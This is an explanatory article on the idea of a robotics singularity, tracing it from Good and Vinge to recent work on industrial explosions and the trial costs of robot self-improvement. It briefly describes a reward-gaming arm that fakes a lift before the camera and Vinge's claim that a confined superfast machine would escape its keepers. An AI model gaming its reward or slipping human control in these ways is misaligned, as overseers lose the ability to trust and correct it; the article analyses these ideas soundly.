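# The idea of a technological singularity in robotics: robots that improve themselves beyond human understanding and control

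## What does a singularity in robotics mean?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes too fast for people to predict or control. In a robotics singularity, robots would improve their own skills, bodies and production so quickly that people could no longer follow or direct the process.

The idea of a singularity in robotics combines two older ideas. The first is that a machine clever enough to design machines could set off runaway growth in machine intelligence. The second is that a machine able to build machines could multiply without human labour. These ideas have separate histories and rest on different assumptions, and in principle either could come true without the other.

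Robot engineers also use the word "singularity" for a position in which an arm cannot move its hand in some direction. For example, a fully stretched arm cannot reach any further out. This usage comes from the mathematics of jointed mechanisms and is unrelated to the technological singularity.

### Where the idea comes from

The word goes back to a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his late friend, Ulam (1958) recalled discussing how ever faster technical progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam gave the idea only one sentence and did not say what would cause the singularity. Just before that sentence, he reported von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science, so the remark may have been more about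 ways of life than machines. Von Neumann was also working on a theory of automata, later known for its self-reproducing machines, but Ulam did not connect that work to the singularity.

*AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments (Muehlhauser, 2012), quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing as saying in 1951 that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip people, who should at some stage expect them to take control. The statistician I. J. Good (1959) then described a feedback mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can put it to work designing an even better one, and at that point an "explosion" will occur.

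Good (1965) set out the argument in full in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. This is the intelligence explosion, the hypothesis that AI able to improve AI sets off an accelerating rise in machine intelligence. Good thought the conclusion unquestionable. The argument gives a reason to expect further improvement, but it does not settle the pace. If each generation of machine is harder to improve than the one before, the rise could slow down even as the designers become cleverer.

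Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined Good's mechanism to the word "singularity". His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the idea in print. He gave a fuller statement ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), where he defined the event as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected the technical means for superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

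Vinge's main support was an analogy with evolution. Natural selection is slow because it has to try out every variant in the real world. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such trials faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left the lower animals. The analogy assumes that an imagined trial is a good enough substitute for a real one. This is true for chess but often not for physical tasks such as gripping a wet glass, and the difference matters a great deal for robots.

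Robots hardly feature in Vinge's definition of the singularity. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, none of which requires a robot: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He insisted that superhuman minds were the essence of the singularity, and wrote that without them there would be only a glut of technical riches. By this definition, a planet covered in self-building factories would not count as a singularity unless something on it were more intelligent than people.

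### How robots came into it

The idea that machines might reproduce is much older than the computer. Taylor and Dorin, who have traced early writing on machines that reproduce and evolve, begin their account of the nineteenth century with the English author Samuel Butler. He published *Darwin Among the Machines* in 1863, a few years after *The Origin of Species* appeared.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the ideas of machine reproduction and self-improvement in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent robots to take over the development of human culture, "including their own construction and increasingly rapid self-improvement, without us". Sooner or later, he wrote, machines would handle their own maintenance, reproduction and self-improvement. This version requires bodies because, although software can revise software, a machine needs hands, or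 other machines that have them, to repair or reproduce itself.

Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) describes how research groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs could already prove theorems and play good checkers, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Some twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon had chess computers of grandmaster strength, but its roboticists had only a complex and unreliable machine for moving the pieces. Moravec argued that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do it superbly without our noticing. Abstract reasoning, he argued, is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it. If he was right, a machine could advance quickly in mathematics and still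 be clumsy at handling everyday objects.

Moravec proposed four generations of general-purpose robot, at about a decade each. The first would have a lizard's sense of space, the second a mouse's ability to adapt, the third a monkey's imagination and the fourth human reasoning. In the preface to *Robot* (1998), he admitted that the household robots he had hoped for in 1988 had not come, because no one bought the early machines and the companies behind them failed.

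That did not change his view of where things were going. The blog post *Machines break down?* (2009) reproduces the opening passage of *Robot*, in which Moravec observed that things thrown up come down until something flies fast enough to escape. He argued that "machines break down" would likewise stop being true once machines could design, diagnose and repair themselves. After reaching "escape velocity", they would grow more capable without further human help. The passage gives no way to measure how near that threshold is. In his preview of *Robot*, Moravec separated "tame" superintelligences, which people might induce to look after them for a while, from "wild" ones beyond human constraint. He believed that the future belonged to the wild ones, but this troubled him less than it did many of his readers because he regarded robots as humanity's children.

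One of the troubled readers was Bill Joy, a founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with their machines and later dated the singularity to 2045. Kurzweil's forthcoming book alarmed Joy, and *Robot* alarmed him further. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the magazine Wired, Joy (2000) argued that the danger lay in replication. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". He grouped robots with engineered organisms and nanobots (machines on the scale of molecules) because all three could copy themselves. He thought computers might be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030, and that it was then only a small step to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself.

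That small step is questionable. A microbe copies itself from the material around it, but a human-sized robot needs motors, bearings and computer chips, each made through a long chain of other machines. Intelligence alone does not provide any of these parts. Joy's grouping makes sense as a warning about replicators in general, but it overlooks what is specific to robots.

In 2014 the robotics site Robohub linked to a sceptical article on the singularity, one of a series on the myths of robotics. In a short accompanying comment, *The Singularity*, Payne (2014) wrote that he thought robots that build factories to build more robots were a much stronger candidate for a robotic singularity than AI. He thought that only unavoidable limits on resources would hold them back, and that whoever got in early would become the tycoons of the age. Payne offered no calculation, but his comment is useful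 because he counted as a singularity exactly what Vinge had ruled out, a glut of technical riches with no superhuman mind behind it.

### Three readings

So a person who talks about a singularity in robotics could mean one of three rather different things.

The robots might simply be the bodies of a superintelligent AI. In this case, the runaway self-improvement happens in software, along the lines Good described, and the AI then uses robots to act on the world. The robots make the outcome more consequential but don't start the process. Evidence about whether this will happen would therefore come mainly from AI research and only secondarily from robotics.

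Or robots might improve their own learning. The runaway growth would then be in physical skill, driven by a robot's experience of the world. Hod Lipson, a mechanical engineer at Cornell University, described something similar in Scientific American's *Machine Self-awareness* (2010), when he spoke of machines getting better at "learning how to learn". He thought that this led towards consciousness. The singularity hypothesis does not require consciousness, since a machine could become very good at acquiring skills without being aware of anything.

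A singularity in robotics could also mean that robots build better robots. Payne reads it this way, as does Joy, with more dread. The number of machines and what they can produce would both grow. Intelligence helps, but it could stay level for years while the number of machines rose.

Only the last two readings involve robots causing the acceleration themselves. Knowing how robots learn helps explain how either could work and where it might stall.

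### An arm that keeps missing

A hypothetical robot arm on a workbench uses a gripper and an overhead camera to try to pick up mugs. It keeps missing because the gripper closes a centimetre to the left of the handle.

The fault may well lie in the policy, the controller that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Many times a second, the policy takes in the camera image and the joint angles and outputs a small motion. It is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers, so there is no line of code that makes the robot aim too far left and that an engineer could correct. She has to train the policy again, or train it differently.

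A simple policy may work only for one particular mug on one particular bench. A vision-language-action model is a general policy that takes images and an instruction, such as "put the mug on the shelf", and outputs movements. Developers commonly start from a network already trained on many pictures and texts, so it can identify a mug in an image before it has ever moved an arm. The model still needs training on data from robot arms to learn to grasp the mug.

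One source of experience is demonstration. A person steers the arm by remote control through a few hundred good grasps while a computer records the camera images and the person's movements. Training then adjusts the network until its movements resemble the person's. But good demonstrations contain few mistakes. Once the gripper has drifted left, the arm is in a position the demonstrator never got into, and the policy has little relevant training data. Its next movement is likely to be worse, and the errors accumulate.

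Alternatively, the arm can practise for a reward. It tries repeatedly, a scoring rule gives it a point whenever the mug leaves the table, and training makes the movements that led to points more likely. Moravec sketched a version of this for his second generation of robots. Each step of a task would have several alternatives, each with a weight. "Pain" programs would lower the weights of recent choices after a collision, and "pleasure" programs would raise them after a job well done. A robot that kept banging its elbow on the cabinet while chopping beef would gradually switch hands. With rewards, a robot can outdo its teacher, which is difficult if it only copies. But this takes a very large number of attempts, and on a real bench somebody has to put the mug back after each one and clear up any that break.

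In simulation, thousands of copies of the arm can practise at once, faster than real time and without breaking anything. Moravec expected his third generation of robots to cook the meal many times in simulation, learning from each simulated bump as though it had happened, before touching a real pan. He also expected that it would take "a large community of patient researchers" to build good simulators. Small physical details are hard to model. The real mug may be more slippery than the simulated one, a lamp may throw glare across the glaze, and the rubber on the gripper may have worn. A policy that hardly ever misses in simulation may therefore miss constantly on a real arm. This difference in performance is called the sim-to-real gap. Vinge's analogy has the same weakness, because it also relies on fast imagined trials in place of slow real ones.

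### The two loops

In all of this, people have done most of the work of improvement. They chose the scoring rule, built the simulator, decided when to retrain and checked whether the new policy was better than the old one. Together, these tasks form the improvement procedure, which is whatever collects and evaluates experience, trains the robot and selects which changes to keep.

In the learning loop, robots use their experience to get better at tasks, and eventually to get better at improving. For example, a robot arm might practise picking up mugs overnight, and a fixed procedure would then retrain its policy on the results so that it misses fewer by morning. But once the arm has gone from missing every second mug to missing one in a hundred, it has almost nothing left to gain from more of the same practice. For each improvement to speed up the next, the robot would have to change the training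 procedure as well. It might discover that practising with the handle turned away from the camera is ten times as useful as other practice, and apply that to bottles and door handles, so that each new skill takes fewer attempts than the last. Only this second kind of improvement, called recursive self-improvement, could justify talk of a singularity.

In the manufacturing loop, robots build the robots and factories that build the next robots. A robot arm, for example, could work on an assembly line that makes more arms. If every arm helped to make one more arm each year, and none wore out, one arm would become two after a year, four after two years and about a thousand after ten. This growth would not require the arms to become any cleverer. But an arm on an assembly line assembles parts that came from somewhere else, so the loop is closed only to the extent that robots also make those parts,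 mine the metal and put up the building.

Each loop could speed up the other. A thousand arms gather a thousand times as much experience in a day as one, and arms that make fewer mistakes can build more arms. But either loop could run without the other. Robots could become excellent learners while people in ordinary factories still built them slowly, or they could multiply quickly while running a policy that nobody had updated for years.

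### Three claims that can come apart

In the 2010 Scientific American article, Kurzweil predicted that self-improving machines would eventually evolve beyond people's ability to control or even understand them. This prediction combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the machines improve themselves, that people stop understanding how, and that people can no longer direct or stop them.

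A robot arm that practises overnight improves itself in a small way, but its engineers may keep full control of it. Each morning they can test the new policy, compare it with the previous day's and restore the old one if they don't like the results.

People can stop understanding a robot while they still control it, and to some extent this has already happened. An engineer may be unable to explain from the numbers in a robot arm's neural network why the arm drifts to the left, even if it has stopped learning, but she can still switch it off. I. J. Good imagined a much more extreme case. Ultraintelligent machines would design later machines, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He still hoped that people might stay in control, provided that the first ultraintelligent machine was docile enough to tell them how.

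Control can also fail without any self-improvement. Joy reprinted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, because he felt he had to confront its reasoning even though he abhorred Kaczynski's crimes. Kaczynski supposed that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decided better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. The machines in his account don't seize power, and although they become more intelligent over time, the argument works just as well if human engineers make all the improvements. Payne describes the opposite case, in which robots multiply as fast as resources allow but particular companies and investors still own them. Most people might then have no say over the robots because the owners would control them.

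The sharpest disagreement is over whether people could control machines that rapidly improve themselves. Vinge thought they could not. He argued that a confined machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually get free by giving them helpful advice. Rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it less able than unrestricted machines, and competition would favour those machines. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, disagreed in Scientific American. He argued that machines follow the logic of their programming, and that a properly programmed machine will not acquire some supernatural power. He made an exception for intelligence that somebody builds into weapons where no one can keep watch.

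Lipson's remark in the same article shows what the two disagree about. He says the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's famous laws, which forbid a robot to harm people, "assume that you program the robot". That assumption fails once robots program one another. It already holds only partly for the arm, because its engineers wrote the scoring rule and the training program, but the behaviour came out of the training. Suppose the camera awards the points, and the arm learns to earn one by holding its gripper in front of the lens so that the mug looks lifted. The arm would be following its programming exactly without lifting the mug.

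## How does it differ from an intelligence explosion in software?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI programs while the computers they run on stay the same. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) asks whether this could happen once AI can do all the work of AI researchers. The improvements it considers include better network designs, training methods and training data. None of these requires a new machine, whereas both robot loops depend on machines that somebody has to build and maintain.

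### One turn of each loop

In the software loop, an AI system proposes a change, for instance to a training program, and tests it on a small network. It keeps the change if the results improve, and eventually trains a successor that continues the research. The robot loops follow the same general steps but require different resources.

| | Software loop | Learning loop | Manufacturing loop |
|---|---|---|---|
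| What improves | AI programs | Robots' skills, and eventually the way they learn | The number of machines and, if designs improve, the machines |
| What a copy costs | Computing time | Almost nothing for a policy, but a whole robot for another body | Materials, energy and machine time |
| How long a cycle takes | Hours for a small experiment, months for a new system | Hours or days of practice and testing | A year or more if it includes a new factory |
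| What comes from outside | Chips and electricity | Robots, objects, repairs and often a person to tidy up | Whatever parts, materials and energy the robots do not supply |

The learning loop is partly software. An improved policy is a file that engineers can load onto a thousand identical arms about as easily as onto one. But physical arms had to gather the experience used to train it, and more arms will have to test it. Robot-hours therefore limit the learning loop much as computing power limits the software loop, because both determine how many ideas engineers can try at once.

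In the manufacturing loop, each additional robot has to be built, whereas software can be copied. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, compares the two cases. Once developers have trained a powerful AI system, they can run millions of copies in parallel, but if somebody perfected a humanoid robot tomorrow, it would still take years to produce millions of them.

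### When software progress would accelerate

As with Good's ultraintelligent machines, research handed over to AI would not necessarily keep getting faster. The easy discoveries tend to come first, so an explosion depends on whether the AI systems doing the research improve faster than the remaining discoveries get harder.

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use *r* for the returns to software research, defined as the number of times AI performance doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research ever done in the field, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before.

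Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and the first doubling of cumulative effort takes a year. The next doubling requires twice the work, but the AI systems are now 2^*r* times as productive. It therefore takes 2/2^*r* times as long:

- If *r* is 2, the second doubling takes six months, the third three months, and so on.
- If *r* is 1, every doubling takes a year. Performance grows quickly but at a steady rate.
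- If *r* is ½, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. Performance still rises, but more and more slowly.

Progress accelerates only when *r* is greater than 1. With *r* at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, so the model must break down before then.

Eth and Davidson judge whether *r* exceeds 1 by comparing how quickly AI software has improved with how quickly the number of researchers has grown. One analysis they use found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. A rougher analysis found that the cost of running such models had halved about every 3.6 months since November 2021. They settle on a halving time of six months for both. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has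 grown, which would put *r* above 1.

Some of the apparent return on research effort in this record may have come from computing power, because researchers had more and more of it for their experiments in those years. In a software explosion, that supply would stop growing. Eth and Davidson recognise the fixed supply as a major obstacle, along with the months it can take to train each new system. They reply that better algorithms have already reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, and could continue to do so. This makes an explosion plausible, but it does not show that the savings would arrive fast enough.

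The value of *r* could also change. Davidson and Houlden account for how far current software is from the best possible. As programs approached that limit, improvement would slow, however high *r* had been at the start.

The same condition applies to the learning loop, since finding better ways to train robots is also research. But Eth and Davidson's evidence comes from software, so it gives no value of *r* for robot learning.

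### Why copying machines is different

The manufacturing loop can grow without any discoveries, because a second robot arm of an old design is as useful as the first. A software loop on fixed computers can grow only through new discoveries, such as better training methods, since finding the same method twice adds nothing.

For robots to multiply by copying themselves, each machine must on average make more than one replacement before it wears out, and every copy needs parts, materials and energy. AI programs can be copied far more cheaply than robot arms, but a fixed stock of chips can soon run no more copies, and factories then have to make more chips.

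Copying alone also gives a constant growth rate. For growth to accelerate, machines have to become easier to make. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots became twice as easy to make, their growth rate would double. Manufacturers usually find ways to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar guess from the record of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. In this model, growth speeds up as long as costs keep falling with experience. If costs fall more slowly, the acceleration takes longer, but there is no threshold like *r* = 1 that they have to reach.

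This reasoning helps explain why Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, claims that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software.

This is persuasive as a claim about growth if the robots can supply everything they need. If they can make every part of a robot except the bearings, their number can grow no faster than the supply of bearings. A commenter on the podcast page made a similar point, that the bottleneck in manufacturing had always been tooling and supply chains rather than design. Davidson and Hadshar accept that a single kind of machine or infrastructure could hold back all the others if its cost fell slowly. They imagine a set of factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, rather than any one robot copying itself.

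The claim is weaker if recursive self-improvement means getting better at improving. Robot arms that build more arms of the same design do not improve anything. Costs have fallen in existing industries partly because human engineers kept finding savings, and in a robot economy something else would have to do that work. The manufacturing loop can therefore grow without new discoveries, but it needs them to accelerate.

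The physicist Damon Binder, interviewed by Moorhouse (2026) in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, has estimated the speed of an industrial explosion from economic data. A commenter introducing a repost of the interview objected that Binder's analyses show such an explosion is possible but provide very little information about its likelihood. Similarly, the argument from copying shows how a closed loop would grow, but not that anyone will close it.

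### Which would come first?

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion and to be slower at first. It would begin later because mental work is easier to automate than physical work. The tasks in AI research are less varied than physical tasks, and they take place entirely on computers, which avoids the complications of the physical world. Documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings also show how people do them, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather.

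Davidson and Hadshar expect the slower pace partly because of current rates of progress. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. They think robot technology doubles in efficiency perhaps every one to four years. They add that the manufacturing loop has longer delays, because building a complex factory takes longer than training an AI system.

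The delays are the better reason to expect a slower explosion in robotics than in software. A new factory currently takes one to two years to build, and even determined builders who finish in less than a year take longer than a training run of a few months. Very capable AI might shorten the work by planning it better, but concrete would still have to set and machines would still have to arrive.

The comparison of doubling times is less convincing. The figure for robots is a guess, and its range includes the two years given for chips. All these rates also describe progress led by human researchers. A field may move slowly because its problems are hard or because few people work on it. Automated researchers would help much more in the second case, so the field that is slower today might not be slower after automation.

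The two explosions might also overlap. In Davidson and Hadshar's account, the first stage of the industrial explosion needs no new robots. AI systems would watch manual workers through cameras and microphones, give each of them advice in real time and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold, assuming that workers become twice as productive, organisations run three times as well, and the number of manual workers doubles as people leave jobs that AI has taken over. The estimate is generous, since ten times the output would also need far more materials and probably more machines. The gain would also happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

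Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the company Mechanize, doubt that it makes sense to single out intelligence. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they compared the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines became far more powerful, but mines, railways, firms and markets changed as well. If the comparison holds, a software explosion may not run its course before industry begins to change.

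Another view is that AI needs robots before it can keep improving itself. A 2014 article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies argued that an AI could improve its own software but not its hardware. It might design a better computer, but it could not gather the raw materials and build one without autonomous robots or willing people. Its existing computers would then limit how far it could improve, and they would eventually wear out.

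This is right that there is a ceiling, but it leaves open how high the ceiling is. Eth and Davidson think a software explosion could make AI dramatically more capable within months on existing computers. The exception for willing people also matters a lot. People are already paid to build chips and data centres for AI companies, so an AI would need robots only if people refused to help or worked too slowly.

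AI can keep improving for some time with people doing the physical work, but robots could not run an economy without much better AI. A factory that expanded itself would have to install unfamiliar equipment, find faults and repair its own machines, and no one could program every movement in advance. Davidson and Hadshar's estimates for self-reproducing robots assume that there is already plenty of cheap AI to control them. Advanced AI is therefore more likely to come first, although roboticists disagree about how much it would improve robots' hands.

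### What physical trials change

Even if AI did come first, and was better than any human engineer at designing robot policies, it would still have to find out whether its designs worked. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) both review attempts to bring self-improvement from software to robots. They find that trial and error is slower, less informative and harder to undo in the physical world than in software.

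When a program fails a test, a developer can often inspect its complete state, but a robot observes only part of what happens to it. A robot arm that drops a mug may record only that the mug fell. The arm may have aimed badly, or aimed well and let the mug slip, and these faults need different repairs. Force sensors may distinguish them, but a camera may not.

Even deciding whether an attempt succeeded can be difficult. Luo and colleagues cite a benchmark that tested 13 automatic success detectors on 2,197 real and simulated attempts. The best detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This score averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector identifies correctly, so guessing would earn 0.5. A robot arm that relied on such a detector would often learn from attempts that had been wrongly labeled.

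Robots must also act in real time. Luo and colleagues describe an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, an AI model made by OpenAI, on simulated robot tasks. The tasks allowed between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, but the model spent an average of 55 minutes computing while the simulator waited. On a real humanoid robot, deliberation took up about 90% of each run, and one manipulation trial lasted more than an hour. Faster computers would cut the thinking time but would not speed up physical events, such as a mug falling.

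A program can restart instantly, but when a robot practises moving a mug, somebody has to put the mug back after every attempt. Some laboratories train a second policy to reset the mug, but that policy needs practice too.

Practice also wears the robot out. The rubber on the gripper thins, the joints loosen and the camera drifts out of alignment. If an arm does worse this month than last, it may have a worse policy or just a worn gripper. Engineers can restore last month's policy from a file, but they can't undo an injury or physical damage to the robot and the objects it handles that way. Because people often share a robot's workspace, its designers have to rule out some experiments that might have been informative.

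This is a particular problem for recursive self-improvement. A robot that learns only to pick up mugs gets some information from every attempt, but a system that tries to improve the training procedure has to change the procedure, train a policy with it and see how well the policy performs. Testing each change therefore takes at least one whole round of physical trials. Luo and colleagues expect records of these changes to build up more slowly than ordinary robot experience, and the system has nothing else from which to learn how to improve training.

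### How many trials does it take to see an improvement?

Suppose the arm from the previous section succeeds in 90% of its attempts, and a new policy raises this to 95%. That would be valuable, since it halves the number of failures. But in 20 attempts, the old policy would fail about twice and the new one about once, and such a small difference could easily be luck.

A standard calculation gives the number of trials needed. It begins with two choices about error. With a significance level of 5%, engineers accept a one-in-twenty chance of seeing a difference between two equally good policies. With 80% power, they have a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The number of trials for each version is then roughly

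(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two choices about error. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the engineers want to detect. In 430 trials, the old policy would fail about 43 times and the new one about 21 times, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance.

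Testing two versions takes about 860 trials in total. At two minutes per trial, including the time to put the mug back, that is about 29 robot-hours. A comparable software test could run all 860 attempts at once on enough computers, and nobody would have to reset any objects.

Testing takes longer as robots get better. To tell a 99% success rate from 98%, the arm would need about 2,300 trials per version, or roughly 155 robot-hours for both versions. The failure rate would again have halved, but there would be far fewer failures to count. Each further improvement would therefore take longer to confirm, whereas a runaway process requires improvements to come faster.

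Researchers often run far fewer trials than this. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, reports that ten attempts at one task leave an uncertainty of about 19 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 90%. It recommends at least 100 attempts for comparisons on a single task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, even though that gap is twice as wide as the one between 90% and 95%. These figures assume that the trials are independent. If one badly placed lamp affects a whole afternoon's attempts, a hundred trials may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones.

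Better statistics can reduce the number of trials needed. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes a test that checks the results as they arrive and stops once the answer is clear, so close comparisons take longer than easy ones. *Physical AI* reports that such a test can save up to 32% of the trials.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to scores that give credit for partial progress. An arm that lifts the mug and then drops it has done better than one that never touches it, but a plain count of successes misses this difference. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, puts the saving from graded scores at about 45%. If the full saving applied to the mug task, the comparison would still take about 16 robot-hours.

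Engineers could also keep a new policy without such strong evidence. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated pushing task in which a very cautious acceptance rule rejected every update, and always adopting the update led to better learning than either of the stricter rules tested. In another simulated study, however, accepting every revision to a robot's supporting software made the robot worse within a few rounds, while requiring each revision to beat the current version raised success on new tasks from 51% to 67%. Skipping the tests saves robot-hours, but then no one knows whether the robot is improving.

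### When does the set-up pay for itself?

Laboratories can use equipment to reduce the human labour that robot trials need. For example, a tray that tips a mug back onto the bench would let a robot arm practise all night without a person in the room. But somebody has to build and maintain the tray.

Luo and colleagues give a simple rule for such investments. If setting something up costs *C*₀, and the *i*-th use saves *sᵢ* but requires maintenance of *mᵢ*, the investment pays off only when

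Σ(*sᵢ* − *mᵢ*) > *C*₀

before a change of robot, task or surroundings makes it useless. In other words, savings net of maintenance must exceed the set-up cost while the equipment is still of use.

Suppose engineers spend 40 hours building the tray. Each night it saves them an hour of picking up mugs but needs 12 minutes of upkeep, a net saving of 48 minutes. They recover the time they spent building it after 50 nights. If the laboratory buys a new arm after 30 nights and the tray does not fit it, they have recovered only 24 of the 40 hours.

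Luo and colleagues apply the rule separately to each resource, because an hour of human time cannot make up for a worn-out motor. They treat the rule as a design guide and note that the studies they review do not yet estimate it.

Under this rule, if robots get new hands or new tasks every month, any equipment that takes longer than a month to pay for itself is a waste. Faster improvement therefore leaves less time to recover the cost of the equipment that makes improvement cheap. Software tools go out of date too, but copying and changing them is usually much cheaper than rebuilding a workbench. Robots could reduce the problem by building the equipment themselves, or by using designs that fit many kinds of arm.

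### How far do simulation and fleets help?

Simulation is most useful for throwing out bad ideas. Engineers might try a hundred training procedures on simulated arms and test only the best two on a real one. Luo and colleagues recommend this kind of screening. It could save thousands of robot-hours if the simulator ranks the procedures in roughly the right order.

More training in simulation can make a robot perform worse in reality. Some robots train inside a learned world model, a network that predicts what would happen after each movement. Luo and colleagues describe a study in which long training inside such a model kept raising the predicted reward while success on the real robot fell, because the policy had adapted to small errors in the predictions. Only trials on the real robot could reveal this, so a laboratory cannot move all its testing into simulation.

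Simulated trials can also reduce the number of real trials needed in the final comparison. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that pairing the two saves up to a quarter of the hardware trials when their results closely agree, and none when the results are almost unrelated. For the mug, a one-quarter reduction would cut 29 robot-hours to about 22. Simulation can therefore replace real trials much better in the early, rough stages of the search than in the final check.

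A fleet of robots helps in a different way, by running real trials at the same time. In principle, 29 identical arms could finish the mug comparison in an hour, but they would still use 29 robot-hours, and 29 mugs would need putting back. Small differences between the arms would also add some variation.

Results from actual fleets are encouraging but limited. Luo and colleagues cite one system, SOP, whose reported performance rose almost in proportion to the number of robots sending it experience. In another, ENPIRE, AI agents that write code improved the training of real robots. On a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block into place, using eight robots instead of one cut the time to reach a target from about five hours to two. But the eight robots used about 16 robot-hours instead of five and stood idle for more of the time, and the agents' use of computing grew faster than the number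 of robots.

Better scheduling may remove some of this waste, but part of the delay comes from having to do the work in sequence. The agents have to see the result of one change before they can choose a sensible next one, and extra robots cannot test a change that no one has thought of yet. A learning loop that relied on larger fleets for its speed would also depend on how quickly factories could build robots.

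## What would count as a robot improving itself recursively?

Suppose the mug-grasping arm misses half its mugs in January but only one in ten by March, and nobody has edited its programs. It has improved itself in the everyday sense. The improvement is recursive only if the arm's way of learning also got better, and we can't tell that from its success rate.

Three surveys from October 2026 try to say what would count as recursive self-improvement in a robot: one by Zhou and colleagues, one by Luo and colleagues, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* by Han, Luo and colleagues (2026). They differ on how much people may help the robot and on what evidence would show that a change in the way it learns was worth making.

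### Why more practice is not enough

A robot arm that practises picking up mugs every night under a fixed training program gets better, but the quality of the program limits how much it can improve. It can reach that limit quite early if the program trains only on successful attempts, because as the arm improves, more of its new data comes from grasps it already makes well. Luo and colleagues cite a study in which data robots collected themselves often brought modest gains, which levelled off and sometimes reversed.

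They also use an example to distinguish practice from a change of procedure. Suppose the scoring rule deducts points when an object slips in the gripper. Training that adjusts the arm's grip under a fixed penalty improves the arm's behaviour, but however long it continues, it doesn't change the penalty. A search that raises the penalty because it was too small changes the procedure.

The program might also refit its success detector every night on the latest pictures. Zhou and colleagues count this as running the existing procedure, because the rule for refitting stays the same. A revision counts as a change to the procedure only if it alters something like the training objective, the choice of practice tasks or the test for accepting a new policy, and the robot keeps it for later rounds.

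It also does not count if an engineer watches the arm, realises that the penalty is too small and raises it herself, because then she, not the robot, has improved the procedure.

### Weights, software, procedure and experience

Zhou and colleagues describe a robot after *k* rounds of improvement by four things:

Sₖ = (Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ, Dₖ)

Θ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers in the networks the robot uses while it works. H is the software around those networks, such as a saved routine for turning a mug whose handle faces away. Φ is the improvement procedure, and D is the stored experience, which includes records of task attempts and earlier changes.

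One stage of the improvement procedure edits the surrounding software, another trains the weights, and a third, the verifier, selects which proposed changes to keep. Whether a component belongs to Θ or Φ depends on what uses it. A network that predicts slipping is part of Θ if the arm uses it during a grasp, and part of Φ if only the training program uses it.

In each round the robot works, adds the results to its stored experience, and applies the procedure:

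(Θₖ₊₁, Hₖ₊₁, Φₖ₊₁) = Φₖ(Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ; Dₖ₊₁)

Φ appears on both sides because the procedure can take itself as an input and produce its successor. If the procedure is fixed, Φₖ₊₁ equals Φₖ in every round, and only the weights, software and experience change.

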